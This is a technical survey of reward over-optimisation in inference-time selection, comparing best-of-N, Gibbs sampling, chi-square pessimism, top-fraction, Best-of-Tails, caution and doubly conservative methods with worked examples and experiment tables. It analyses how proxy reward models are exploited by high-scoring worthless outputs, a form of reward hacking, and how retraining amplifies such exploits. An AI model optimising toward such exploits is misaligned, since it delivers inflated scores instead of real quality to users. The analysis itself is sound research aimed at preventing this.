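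Selection without a KL penalty fails in a similar way. Suppose the errors are independent of the true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail than it does. Kwa and colleagues prove, under mild further conditions, that the mean true reward of outputs scoring above a threshold then approaches the base model's mean as the threshold rises. This happens because an extreme score is almost always the result of a large error, so it is weak evidence of quality.

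### Independent errors with light tails

If Z is finite, errors that are independent of the true reward under the base model do not harm Gibbs sampling, however large they are. The proxy is r = r* + e, where r* is the true reward and e is the error, so exp(β r) = exp(β r*) × exp(β e). Because r* and e are independent, the factor exp(β e) has the same average at every value of r*, and this average cancels when p_β is normalised. The true reward therefore has the same distribution under p_β as it would without error, and its mean rises with β.

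The error's only effect is to move the steered distribution further from the base model. If r* and e are Gaussian with equal variance, the KL divergence at a given β is twice what it would be without the error.

Kwa and colleagues state a related theorem in which the mean true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, given independent light-tailed errors and an unbounded light-tailed true reward. This is too broad as stated, because their definition of a light tail includes the exponential distribution. If the error is exponential with mean 1, p_β exists only for β < 1. If the true reward is also standard Gaussian, its mean under p_β equals β, so it never reaches 1. The theorem holds only if the tails are thin enough to keep Z finite at every β.

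Independence is also a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is a standard Gaussian. The error has variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The proxy is right on average at every level of true reward, but mediocre outputs get nearly all of the extremely high scores. Selecting for higher scores therefore cannot raise the mean true reward without limit. They give the limit as 0 and we calculate it as 1, but their conclusion holds with either value.

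### The tails of two reward models

A text model with a length limit has finitely many outputs, so the scores of its outputs cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues count scores as heavy-tailed in practice if they reach large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well. They tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B.

Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked approximately Gaussian, and so did Starling's scores on the generated texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

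Random samples rarely include the extreme scores that matter here, so Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The highest-scoring sequence they found was so improbable under Llama that returning it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35. Doing so would raise the mean score by less than 0.03.

This is reassuring about these two models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and the tests measured the scores, not the errors. Kwa and colleagues point out that Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall even though open reward models appear to have light tails. They suspect that errors and true reward depend on each other, which can happen even when the tails are light.

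### When a higher β stops helping

A simple condition determines whether raising β helps. Differentiating p_β(x) with respect to β gives p_β(x) times the difference between r(x) and its mean under p_β. Multiplying by r*(x) and summing over all outputs gives

rate of change of the mean true reward = Cov(r*, r), taken under p_β.

The mean true reward rises with β only while the proxy and the true reward have positive covariance under p_β. A proxy can track quality well among ordinary outputs and still have negative covariance with the true reward among the high-scoring outputs that p_β makes more likely.

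We can apply this to the earlier example in which the proxy is the rank u, the true reward is u up to rank 0.95, and every output above that is worthless:

| β | Mean proxy reward | Chance of a worthless output | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 11% | 0.55 |
| 4.5 | 0.79 | 20% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 39% | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 63% | 0.33 |

Gibbs sampling over-optimises here too, and its true reward peaks at 0.59, compared with 0.62 for best-of-N. Best-of-3 achieves a true reward of 0.61 while staying closer to the base model, with a KL divergence of 0.43 compared with 0.57 for Gibbs sampling at its peak. The Gibbs distribution gives the highest mean proxy reward for its divergence, but in this example it does so partly by raising the probability of the worthless outputs with the highest proxy rewards.

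The same thing happens in the setting that Yano and colleagues studied, where correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more. If both groups have Gaussian scores, Gibbs sampling multiplies the odds of a correct answer by

exp(β(μ_c − μ_w) − β²(σ_w² − σ_c²)/2).

The odds of a correct answer peak at β = (μ_c − μ_w)/(σ_w² − σ_c²) and return to their starting value at twice that β. Suppose half of the base model's answers are correct, μ_c − μ_w = 1, σ_c² = 1 and σ_w² = 1.5. Accuracy rises to 73% at β = 2, returns to 50% at β = 4 and falls to 5% at β = 6.

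### An exact example with five outputs

Wahi calculated both methods exactly for a base model with five possible outputs and two different proxies:

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

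Proxy A overrates the two rarest outputs. Gibbs sampling raises the mean true reward from the base model's 0.31 to a peak of 0.67 near β = 6, but the mean falls to 0.40 at β = 20. Best-of-N peaks at nearly the same value, 0.68 at N = 8, and then falls towards 0.10 as it selects output e more often.

Proxy B gives too high a reward to output a, which is worthless and is the base model's most common output. The covariance between B and the true reward is already negative under the base model, so even a small β lowers the expected true reward. The anchor to the base model makes this worse because it preserves a's high base probability.

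Mean true reward declines more slowly with Gibbs sampling, because a outscores c by only 0.05. We calculate a mean true reward of 0.20 at β = 5 and 0.09 at β = 20, compared with 0.05 for best-of-4. Not steering at all is still the best choice under proxy B.

### Tuning with HedgeTune

The best β is 8.4 in one of these examples, 2.0 in another and 0 with proxy B. The proxy scores alone cannot distinguish these cases. Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose HedgeTune, which uses a sample of outputs with both proxy and true rewards to choose a setting:

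1. Replace each proxy score with its rank u.
2. Choose a method, such as best-of-N, and write down how its distribution over ranks depends on its setting θ.
3. Use the true rewards to estimate how quickly the mean true reward changes with θ.
4. Find the θ at which this rate is zero, using a standard root-finding method.

For best-of-N, the condition in step 4 is

∫ r*(u) (1 + N log u) u^(N−1) du = 0.

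In the 0.95 example, the solution is N = 3.94, which rounds to the correct answer, 4. For soft best-of-N with a fixed N, Khalaf and colleagues set the covariance between the true reward and the rank to zero. This condition is exact only as N tends to infinity. In a finite batch, β can only shift probability among the outputs drawn, so the covariance should be computed within each batch, and its average over batches set to zero.

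Root-finding can settle on a lower peak, as in the earlier counterexample with two bands of good outputs. Anyone who has the true rewards could avoid this by estimating the mean true reward at many settings and choosing the one with the highest estimate.

True rewards for a representative sample are harder to get. Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating once, using either a language model as judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. The sample must also be large enough to contain the exploits. If one output in a thousand is an exploit, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, and nothing in such a sample would cause the tuning to stop.

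### Experiments with tuned settings

In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to generate 60,000 replies to one summarisation prompt. A second Pythia model, fine-tuned on human preferences, scored the replies to give the proxy reward. They set the true reward equal to the proxy reward except among the top-scoring replies, where they made it fall linearly as the proxy reward rose.

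As expected, the true reward then rose at first and fell as N increased further. When only the top 5% of replies were affected, soft best-of-N with the best β had a true reward about 10% higher than best-of-N from N ≈ 50 onwards.

This comparison gives both methods the same N, which favours soft best-of-N. A developer who can tune β could instead tune N. In the 0.95 example, Gibbs sampling with a good β reaches 0.59 and best-of-50 reaches 0.07, but best-of-4 reaches 0.62 with far less computation. The practical advantage of soft best-of-N is that a developer can adjust the strength of selection after generating a large batch.

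The second experiment used proxies trained on preferences, so their errors arose naturally. The reward model AlpacaRM served as the true reward. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either clean labels or 25% label noise, and repeated each training run with four random seeds. They then scored 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts.

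When over-optimisation occurred, soft best-of-N with a tuned β reached the peak true reward and avoided the later decline. The best setting was β = 0 for the proxies that disagreed with the true reward from the start, as it was for Wahi's proxy B.

These results show that a good β exists and can be found using true rewards, but not that a β chosen without them would be safe. Yano and colleagues found that the best amount of selection differs between problems, so a single β for all prompts has the same weakness as a single N.

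### Retraining on selected outputs

The fourth premise fails when developers train a model on its own selected outputs and then use the new model as the base for another round. Suppose each round uses soft best-of-N with very large batches and the training reproduces the selected distribution perfectly. The first round turns p into a distribution proportional to p exp(β r). The second multiplies this by exp(β r) again. After t rounds, the model samples from a distribution proportional to

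p(x) exp(tβ r(x)).

A moderate β therefore becomes a large one after enough rounds. In the 0.95 example with β = 2, the mean true reward is 0.55 after one round, 0.59 after two and 0.52 after five. After seven rounds, it is 0.44, which is lower than the original base model's. The KL divergence between consecutive models may look small throughout.

Repeated best-of-N grows stronger much faster. After one round, the winner's rank is at most u with probability u^N, and after t rounds the probability is u^(N^t). Three rounds of best-of-4 are therefore equivalent to one round of best-of-64. In the same example, a second round of best-of-4 lowers the mean true reward from 0.62 to 0.39, whereas a second round of Gibbs sampling at β = 4.5 lowers it from 0.59 to 0.53.

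Retraining also makes rare exploits common. One example is the output that appears once in a million draws and has a mistaken reward of 20. A single round of soft best-of-64 with β = 1 raises its probability to only 0.006%, because most batches don't contain it. Retraining the model after each round raises the probability to 0.4% after two rounds, 23% after three and nearly 100% after four. A batch of 64 seemed safe only because the base model hardly ever produced the exploit.

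Wahi similarly points out that limiting each automatic edit to a prompt does not limit the edits' cumulative effect. One solution is to measure every round's KL penalty from the original base model, so that the target remains p_β however many rounds there are.

### Mixing in original data

Developers can also add data from the original base model to every round. If a fraction α of the training data comes from that model and the rest from selected outputs, the next model is

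p_{t+1}(x) = α p(x) + (1 − α) p_t(x) exp(β r(x)) / Z_t,

where Z_t is the mean of exp(β r) under the current model p_t. Every output now keeps at least α times its original probability, so the model cannot collapse completely onto the highest-scoring outputs. But this sets only a minimum for each output's probability. It does not return the model to p_β, and exploits can still become common.

We calculated the long-run result for the 0.95 example with β = 2:

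| Share of original data | Long-run chance of a worthless output | Long-run mean true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 10% | 79% | 0.13 |
| 50% | 16% | 0.49 |

With 10% original data, the model still ends up far below the base model's 0.45. With 50%, it stays slightly above 0.45, but a single round without mixing would have reached 0.55.

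## Other ways to limit the reward's influence

Gibbs sampling limits the reward's influence by penalising KL divergence from the base model. This penalty stays small even when a very rare output becomes thousands of times more likely, so a few outputs with badly inflated scores can dominate p_β. Other methods penalise such increases more heavily, use only the ranking of the scores, or lower scores that are likely to be wrong.

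### A chi-square penalty

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, replace the KL divergence with the chi-square divergence and choose the distribution q that maximises

E_q[r] − χ²(q‖p)/(2β).

A larger β again gives the reward more influence. (They write β for what is 1/β here, and their chi-square divergence already includes the factor ½.)

To see how this changes the solution, let w(x) = q(x)/p(x) be the factor by which steering multiplies an output's probability. Moving a little probability to x gains r(x) but increases the penalty. Apart from a constant, the extra penalty is log(w)/β for KL and w/β for chi-square. At the maximum, no such move can help, so the gain minus the extra penalty must be the same for every output that q can produce:

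- with KL, r = constant + log(w)/β, so w grows exponentially with the reward;
- with chi-square, r = constant + w/β, so w grows linearly.

Since w can't be negative, the chi-square solution is

q(x) = p(x) × max(0, β(r(x) − λ)),

where the cutoff λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Outputs that score below λ get probability 0.

The earlier example with rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820 shows the difference:

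| Distribution | Reward 0.016 | Reward 0.164 | Reward 0.820 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Gibbs, β = 3 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Chi-square, β = 3 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Gibbs, β = 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Chi-square, β = 10 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Chi-square, β = 20 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

At β = 10 the cutoff is −0.014, below every reward, and the three values of w are 0.30, 1.78 and 8.34. At β = 20 the cutoff rises to 0.095, which removes the worst output. The strength of steering at a given β can differ between the two penalties, but the two weightings have different shapes at any strength. If the rewards span a range R, chi-square weighting multiplies an output's probability by at most 1 + βR, while the Gibbs distribution can multiply it by up to exp(βR). For βR = 10, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

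The chi-square penalty is also large for the failure that Kwa and colleagues constructed with heavy-tailed scores. In the earlier example, the KL divergence is only 0.0003, but the chi-square divergence is about 100 million.

### Coverage and the limits of best-of-N

Huang and colleagues measure a method against a comparator, which is any distribution c with a high mean true reward. The regret is the gap between the comparator's mean true reward and the method's. They define the coverage coefficient as

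C = E_c[c(x)/p(x)],

which equals 1 + χ²(c‖p). A small C means that the base model covers the comparator's outputs well. If the base model solves a problem 5% of the time, and the comparator returns only its correct answers, then c(x)/p(x) is 20 for each of them and C is 20.

Let ε² be the mean squared error of the reward under the base model. Huang and colleagues prove that, for C of at least 16, no method can guarantee a regret below ε√C/4, because the errors may all lie on the outputs the comparator uses. If those outputs have probability 1/C under the base model, their mean squared error can be as large as Cε², and a method cannot detect this from the scores or the base probabilities.

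For best-of-N, their upper bound on the regret is, ignoring constants and logarithms,

RC/N + ε√N,

where the rewards lie between 0 and R. The first term falls as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain an output as good as the comparator's. The second term rises because best-of-N can multiply any output's probability by N. The mean squared error on the selected outputs can therefore reach Nε², which makes the typical error ε√N.

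Balancing the two terms gives a regret of order ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues construct problems on which best-of-N cannot do better, whatever the value of N. With ε = 0.01 and C and R close to 1, ε^(2/3) is about 0.046, nearly five times the general lower bound of 0.01. These are worst-case results, and best-of-N may do much better on a given problem.

Best-of-N is nearly optimal if the largest value of c(x)/p(x) is small, and not only its mean, C. The largest value can be much greater than the mean. If a comparator raises one output's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand and otherwise copies the base model, C is about 2, but the largest ratio is 1,000. When answers are either right or wrong, the comparator can multiply the probability of every right answer by the same factor, which makes the largest ratio equal to C.

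### Inference-time pessimism

To sample from the chi-square distribution, Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm that they call InferenceTimePessimism:

1. Draw N outputs from the base model and query their scores.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the average of max(0, β(r − λ)) over the batch is 1. This requires only sorting the scores.
3. Draw a second batch. Go through it in order and accept each output with probability (r − λ)/(R − λ), or 0 if it scores below λ.
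4. Return the first accepted output. If the program accepts none, return one further draw.

The number of draws needed is of the order of βR, ignoring logarithms. Rejection sampling from the Gibbs distribution can need exp(βR).

The name refers to pessimism in the face of uncertainty, the principle of judging a choice by a cautious estimate of its value. We can derive the guarantee for exact sampling in three steps:

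1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean error under q is at most ε√(1 + χ²(q‖p)).
2. This is at most (1 + χ²(q‖p))/(2β) + βε²/2, because a product ab never exceeds (a² + b²)/2. The mean true reward under q is therefore at least the penalised objective minus a constant, so maximising the objective also maximises a guaranteed minimum for the true reward.
3. The chosen q scores at least as high on the objective as the comparator does. Combining this with steps 1 and 2 gives regret ≤ ε√C + C/(2β) + βε²/2.

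Setting β = √C/ε makes the right-hand side equal to 2ε√C, which is within a factor of 8 of the lower bound. For a fixed β, the guarantee still holds as N grows. Huang and colleagues call this scaling-monotonic, but they note that performance can still fall as N increases if it starts above the guaranteed level.

They also cite an earlier proof that the Gibbs distribution can fail to meet this guarantee at every β. This happens in a modified version of an earlier example, where half of the outputs are failures with score 0, half are good with score 1, and one in a million is a worthless exploit with score 20. Here ε is 0.02 and C is 2, so the guarantee allows a regret of at most 0.057. At the recommended β of 71, chi-square sampling returns a good output 99.9% of the time. By our calculation, Gibbs sampling does so at most 61% of the time, because any β large enough to remove the failures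 makes the exploit common.

Best-of-10 also returns a good output 99.9% of the time in this example, while the chi-square sampler needs more than a thousand draws. The example shows the weakness of a KL penalty more than it supports using a chi-square penalty.

### Experiments with right and wrong answers

Huang and colleagues generated 20,000 responses to each problem in three benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, and MATH (competition problems). Each cell in the table gives the percentage improvement in accuracy over the base model, Phi-3-Mini, first for pessimism with the best β and then for best-of-8,192.

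| Benchmark | OASST reward model | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

Pessimism did better than best-of-N in 8 of the 12 cases, but many of the differences are within the margin of error. The clearest gain was on GSM8K with OASST, the smallest reward model, where best-of-N fell below the base model. The comparison favours pessimism, because it used the best β while best-of-N used a very large fixed N. Huang and colleagues suggest that the gains were small because the answers were either right or wrong, and in that case, according to their theory, a well-chosen N is nearly optimal.

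### Win rate in place of mean reward

Adam Block, a co-author of that paper, later argued that its verdict on best-of-N depends on how one measures success. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, make two changes to the assumptions:

- Success is the win rate, the probability that the returned output is truly better than a random draw from the base model, with ties counting half. Huang and colleagues use mean true reward.
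- The reward model's error is the share of pairs of base-model outputs that it orders wrongly. Huang and colleagues use mean squared error.

The conclusion reverses when success is measured by win rate instead of mean true reward. Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error alone does not guarantee low regret in mean true reward. They also explain that the earlier lower bounds do not carry over to win rate because the proofs rely on a few rare outputs with very high true reward, and missing those outputs hardly affects the win rate.

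For example, suppose 90% of outputs have true reward 0, 9.9% have 0.1 and 0.1% have 1. A method that always returns an output from the middle group gets only a tenth of the possible reward, but its win rate is 95%, compared with 99.95% for a method that always returns one of the best outputs. The win rate suits a chatbot that developers evaluate by pairwise comparisons, but a chemist who needs one exceptional molecule cares about the tenfold difference in reward, which the win rate barely reflects.

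With win rate as the measure, the regret of best-of-N is, up to constants, at most

(M + N) × pairwise error + E_M + exp(−N/M)

for any M. E_M measures gaps in coverage: it is how much of the comparator's probability lies above a cap of M times each output's base probability. Sriraman and Block prove a matching worst-case lower bound for every method, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

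The bound is informative only for very accurate reward models. For example, if the comparator picks evenly from the best 5% of outputs, E_20 is 0. In that case, with N = 100, the bound is 0.13 before constants if the reward model orders one pair in a thousand wrongly. If it orders one pair in a hundred wrongly, the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

The two papers agree when each answer is either right or wrong, because win rate and mean reward then differ only by a constant factor and an added constant. They also agree that best-of-N over-optimises when N is too large.

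### Choosing evenly from the top fraction

Sriraman and Block propose a rule that does not get worse with larger batches. It draws N outputs, keeps the N/M (rounded up) with the highest scores, and returns one of them at random. As N grows, the distribution of returned outputs approaches the base model restricted to its top-scoring fraction 1/M. In this limit, no output is more than M times as likely as under the base model, so exploits that make up a share δ of the base model's outputs make up at most Mδ of the returned outputs, however high they score.

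Sriraman and Block derive the rule from a penalty based on E_M and prove that its regret is at most of the order of E_M + M × pairwise error + 1/N. They also prove that chi-square sampling can have a win-rate regret larger by any chosen factor, even with the best β. A developer still has to choose M. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice where N is easy to limit.

We calculated the highest mean true reward that four methods can reach in earlier examples, each with its best setting:

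| Example | Gibbs | Best-of-N | Chi-square | Top fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% exploits that score 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1% exploits that score 2 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Worthless outputs above rank 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Wahi's proxy A | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The top-fraction rule does best because it gives the highest scores no extra weight. These examples suit it, since the exploits are at the very top and the outputs just below them are nearly as good as any. If true quality rose steeply near the top, weighting the whole fraction equally would lose more quality. Chi-square weighting is still sensitive to the size of the scores. When the exploits score 10, its best result falls to 0.83, below best-of-N's 0.93.

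All four results also depend on using the true rewards to find the best setting. For Wahi's proxy B, which overrates the base model's most common output, all four give at best a negligible gain over not steering.

### Adapting the penalty to the scores

Instead of choosing one penalty for every prompt, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, choose between KL and chi-square according to the highest scores in each batch. They use the Tsallis divergence, a family with a setting α that gives KL as α approaches 1 and chi-square at α = 2. Their weight for an output with reward r is

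(1 + (α − 1)βr)^(1/(α − 1)).

With β = 10 and r = 0.82, this is about 3,600 as α approaches 1, 26 at α = 1.5 and 9.2 at α = 2.

To set α, they scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that an output's chance of scoring within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). They call the tail heavy when κ is large, meaning that many outputs score close to the maximum. For instance, 79% of outputs score above 0.9 at κ = 10, but only one in ten billion does at κ = 0.1. This differs from the heavy tails that Kwa and colleagues studied.

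The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw N outputs and sort their scores.
2. Estimate κ from the K highest scores, where K is about √N. The Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying extreme values, averages log((1 − s)/(1 − r)) over these K scores r, where s is the next score down.
3. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is typically the median estimate over all prompts.
4. Compute the weights and choose one of the N outputs in proportion to them.

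If the top three scores are 0.98, 0.96 and 0.92 and the fourth is 0.84, the three logarithms are 2.08, 1.39 and 0.69, so κ is about 1.39. With κ₀ = 0.1, α is 1.93 and the weights grow almost linearly.

The theoretical case for this rule is weak. Hsu and colleagues compare bounds on the regret and conclude that a large κ favours chi-square. Each bound is ε√(1 + χ²) minus the gain in proxy reward. For the Gibbs distribution, they approximate √(1 + χ²) as 1 + β²/(4κ), which is 1 + 25/κ at β = 10. But this approximation holds only for small β, and we calculate 1 + 1.1/κ at β = 10. With the corrected value, the Gibbs distribution has the better bound at β = 10 unless ε exceeds about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

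The weights at α = 2 also lack the cutoff that the true chi-square solution has. Without it, the probability of the best output in the three-output example can never exceed 48%, however large β is. Hsu and colleagues also describe InferenceTimePessimism without the cutoff, which may partly explain why it stopped improving early in their comparison.

They tested N from 1 to 1,024 on the same three benchmarks, with three base models and four reward models. They also used AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended requests with a learned judge. Best-of-N and soft best-of-N often over-optimised at large N. Best-of-Tails avoided this and reached a higher peak than the pessimistic method in the settings they highlight. In other settings it only matched the better of its rivals, which for Llama-3-3B on MMLU was best-of-N.

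Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate of κ is noisy for batches below about 50. At N = 50, it uses only seven scores, so its standard error is nearly 40%. More fundamentally, κ describes only the proxy scores. Many high scores may mean that the prompt is easy or that the reward model is easy to exploit, and we cannot tell which from κ.

### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

Any rule based only on scores treats two outputs with the same score alike, even if one of them is an exploit. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, add a second measurement, which estimates how unfamiliar an output is to the reward model. They assume that the reward is accurate on typical outputs and unreliable on unusual ones. Their method, called caution, has four steps:

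1. Generate ordinary responses from the base model to a set of training prompts. No labels are necessary.
2. Train a small network to predict the activations in one layer of the reward model on these responses.
3. For each of N new candidates, compute the squared error of the prediction. A large error suggests that the response is unlike those in training.
4. Subtract a multiple of this error from the reward, and return the candidate with the highest result.

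In reinforcement learning, a program that explores a new environment can be given a bonus for reaching states that its network predicts badly. Caution turns this bonus into a penalty. The extra computation is comparable to scoring each candidate a second time.

Yu and colleagues sampled from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scored with OASST and trained the predictor on GSM8K only. BigBench-Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the peak accuracy over all N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

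| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Familiarity only | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |

Caution greatly reduced over-optimisation on GSM8K. On the other two benchmarks, using the penalty alone worked better than combining it with the reward, because familiar-looking answers were more often correct than highly rated ones. This is as much evidence that the OASST reward model is weak as that caution is strong. A stronger reward model would be a harder test of caution.

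The choice of prediction target also affects accuracy. When Yu and colleagues varied the balance between reward and penalty on GSM8K, accuracy at N = 512 reached 81.0% if the network predicted the reward model's activations, but only 74.9% if it predicted those of a random network. They also prove that caution beats best-of-N by a margin that grows as √(log N), but only for a linear reward and under strong conditions.

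They criticise the chi-square penalty as too conservative, because it discourages every departure from the base model, even where the reward is accurate. Caution has a similar drawback, since it can reject an unusual answer that is right. It also can't correct a reward model that overrates common outputs, because those outputs are familiar.

### Why a KL penalty and an uncertainty penalty do different jobs

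An uncertainty penalty can also be added to a Gibbs distribution. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, did this for the design of DNA, RNA and images. Their target distribution is proportional to

p(x) exp(β(r(x) − g(x))),

where g(x) is an upper limit on the error of r(x). They call the approach doubly conservative, because it penalises both divergence from the base model and uncertainty about the reward.

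Both penalties are needed because the base model and the reward model usually learn from different data. For example, a biologist may have a diffusion model trained on a huge collection of natural DNA but laboratory measurements for only a small set of sequences. The KL penalty keeps the output close to natural DNA, but a natural sequence may still be unlike anything in the laboratory data, and its predicted reward may be badly wrong. The uncertainty penalty discourages such sequences, but by itself it doesn't use what the diffusion model has learned about which sequences are valid.

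Uehara and colleagues describe two ways to compute the penalised reward r − g. The first takes g from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value together with its uncertainty. The second trains several reward models on random resamples of the data and uses their lowest prediction in place of r − g. The method then fine-tunes the diffusion model on the penalised reward, with a KL penalty at every denoising step. The inference-time samplers described earlier would also work with this target, since it is a Gibbs distribution with r − g as the reward.

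If g really does limit the error everywhere, a short calculation gives a guarantee. The penalised reward never exceeds the true reward, and it falls short by at most 2g. Since the target maximises the penalised reward minus the KL penalty, its regret against any comparator c is at most

2E_c[g] + KL(c‖p)/β.

The bound depends only on the uncertainty about the comparator's outputs. Exploits do not affect it, however high they score, because a correct g cancels their advantage.

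The result depends heavily on g. In the example with 1% exploits that score 2, suppose g is 0.1 for failures and good outputs and 2 for exploits. The penalised scores are then −0.1 for failures, 0.9 for good outputs and 0 for exploits. At β = 5, the output is good 99.3% of the time, compared with at most 78% for ordinary Gibbs sampling. If g is only 0.5 for exploits, they still score higher than good outputs, and the highest achievable share of good outputs falls to 85%.

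Uehara and colleagues note that building a reliable g requires a reward model flexible enough to represent the true reward. Such a g accounts for error in estimating the reward from the data, but not for properties that were never measured. If the laboratory measured binding but not toxicity, models trained on resampled data will all give a toxic molecule similar scores, so the estimated uncertainty will be small.

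### The methods compared

In the table, "rare" means rare under the base model.

| Method | Selection rule | What it needs to know | Errors it withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs sampling | Weight exp(βr) | A good β | Small errors on any output, and exploits that barely outscore good outputs |
| Chi-square | Weight max(0, β(r − λ)) | A good β, which in theory depends on coverage and mean squared error, and the highest possible reward | Large errors on rare outputs, if the mean squared error is small |
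| Best-of-N | Highest score | A good N | Errors of any size on a share of outputs well below 1/N |
| Top fraction | Equal weight for the top 1/M | A good M | Errors of any size on a share of outputs well below 1/M, even in very large batches |
| Best-of-Tails | Weight between exponential and linear | β, κ₀, the highest possible reward and a batch of at least about 50 | Between those of Gibbs sampling and chi-square, but it chooses without knowing the errors |
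| Caution | Highest score after a penalty for unfamiliarity | Typical responses, the reward model's activations and the size of the penalty | Errors on outputs that look unfamiliar to the reward model |
| Doubly conservative | Weight exp(β(r − g)) | β and a limit g on the error of every output | Errors of any size that g covers, which usually excludes omissions |
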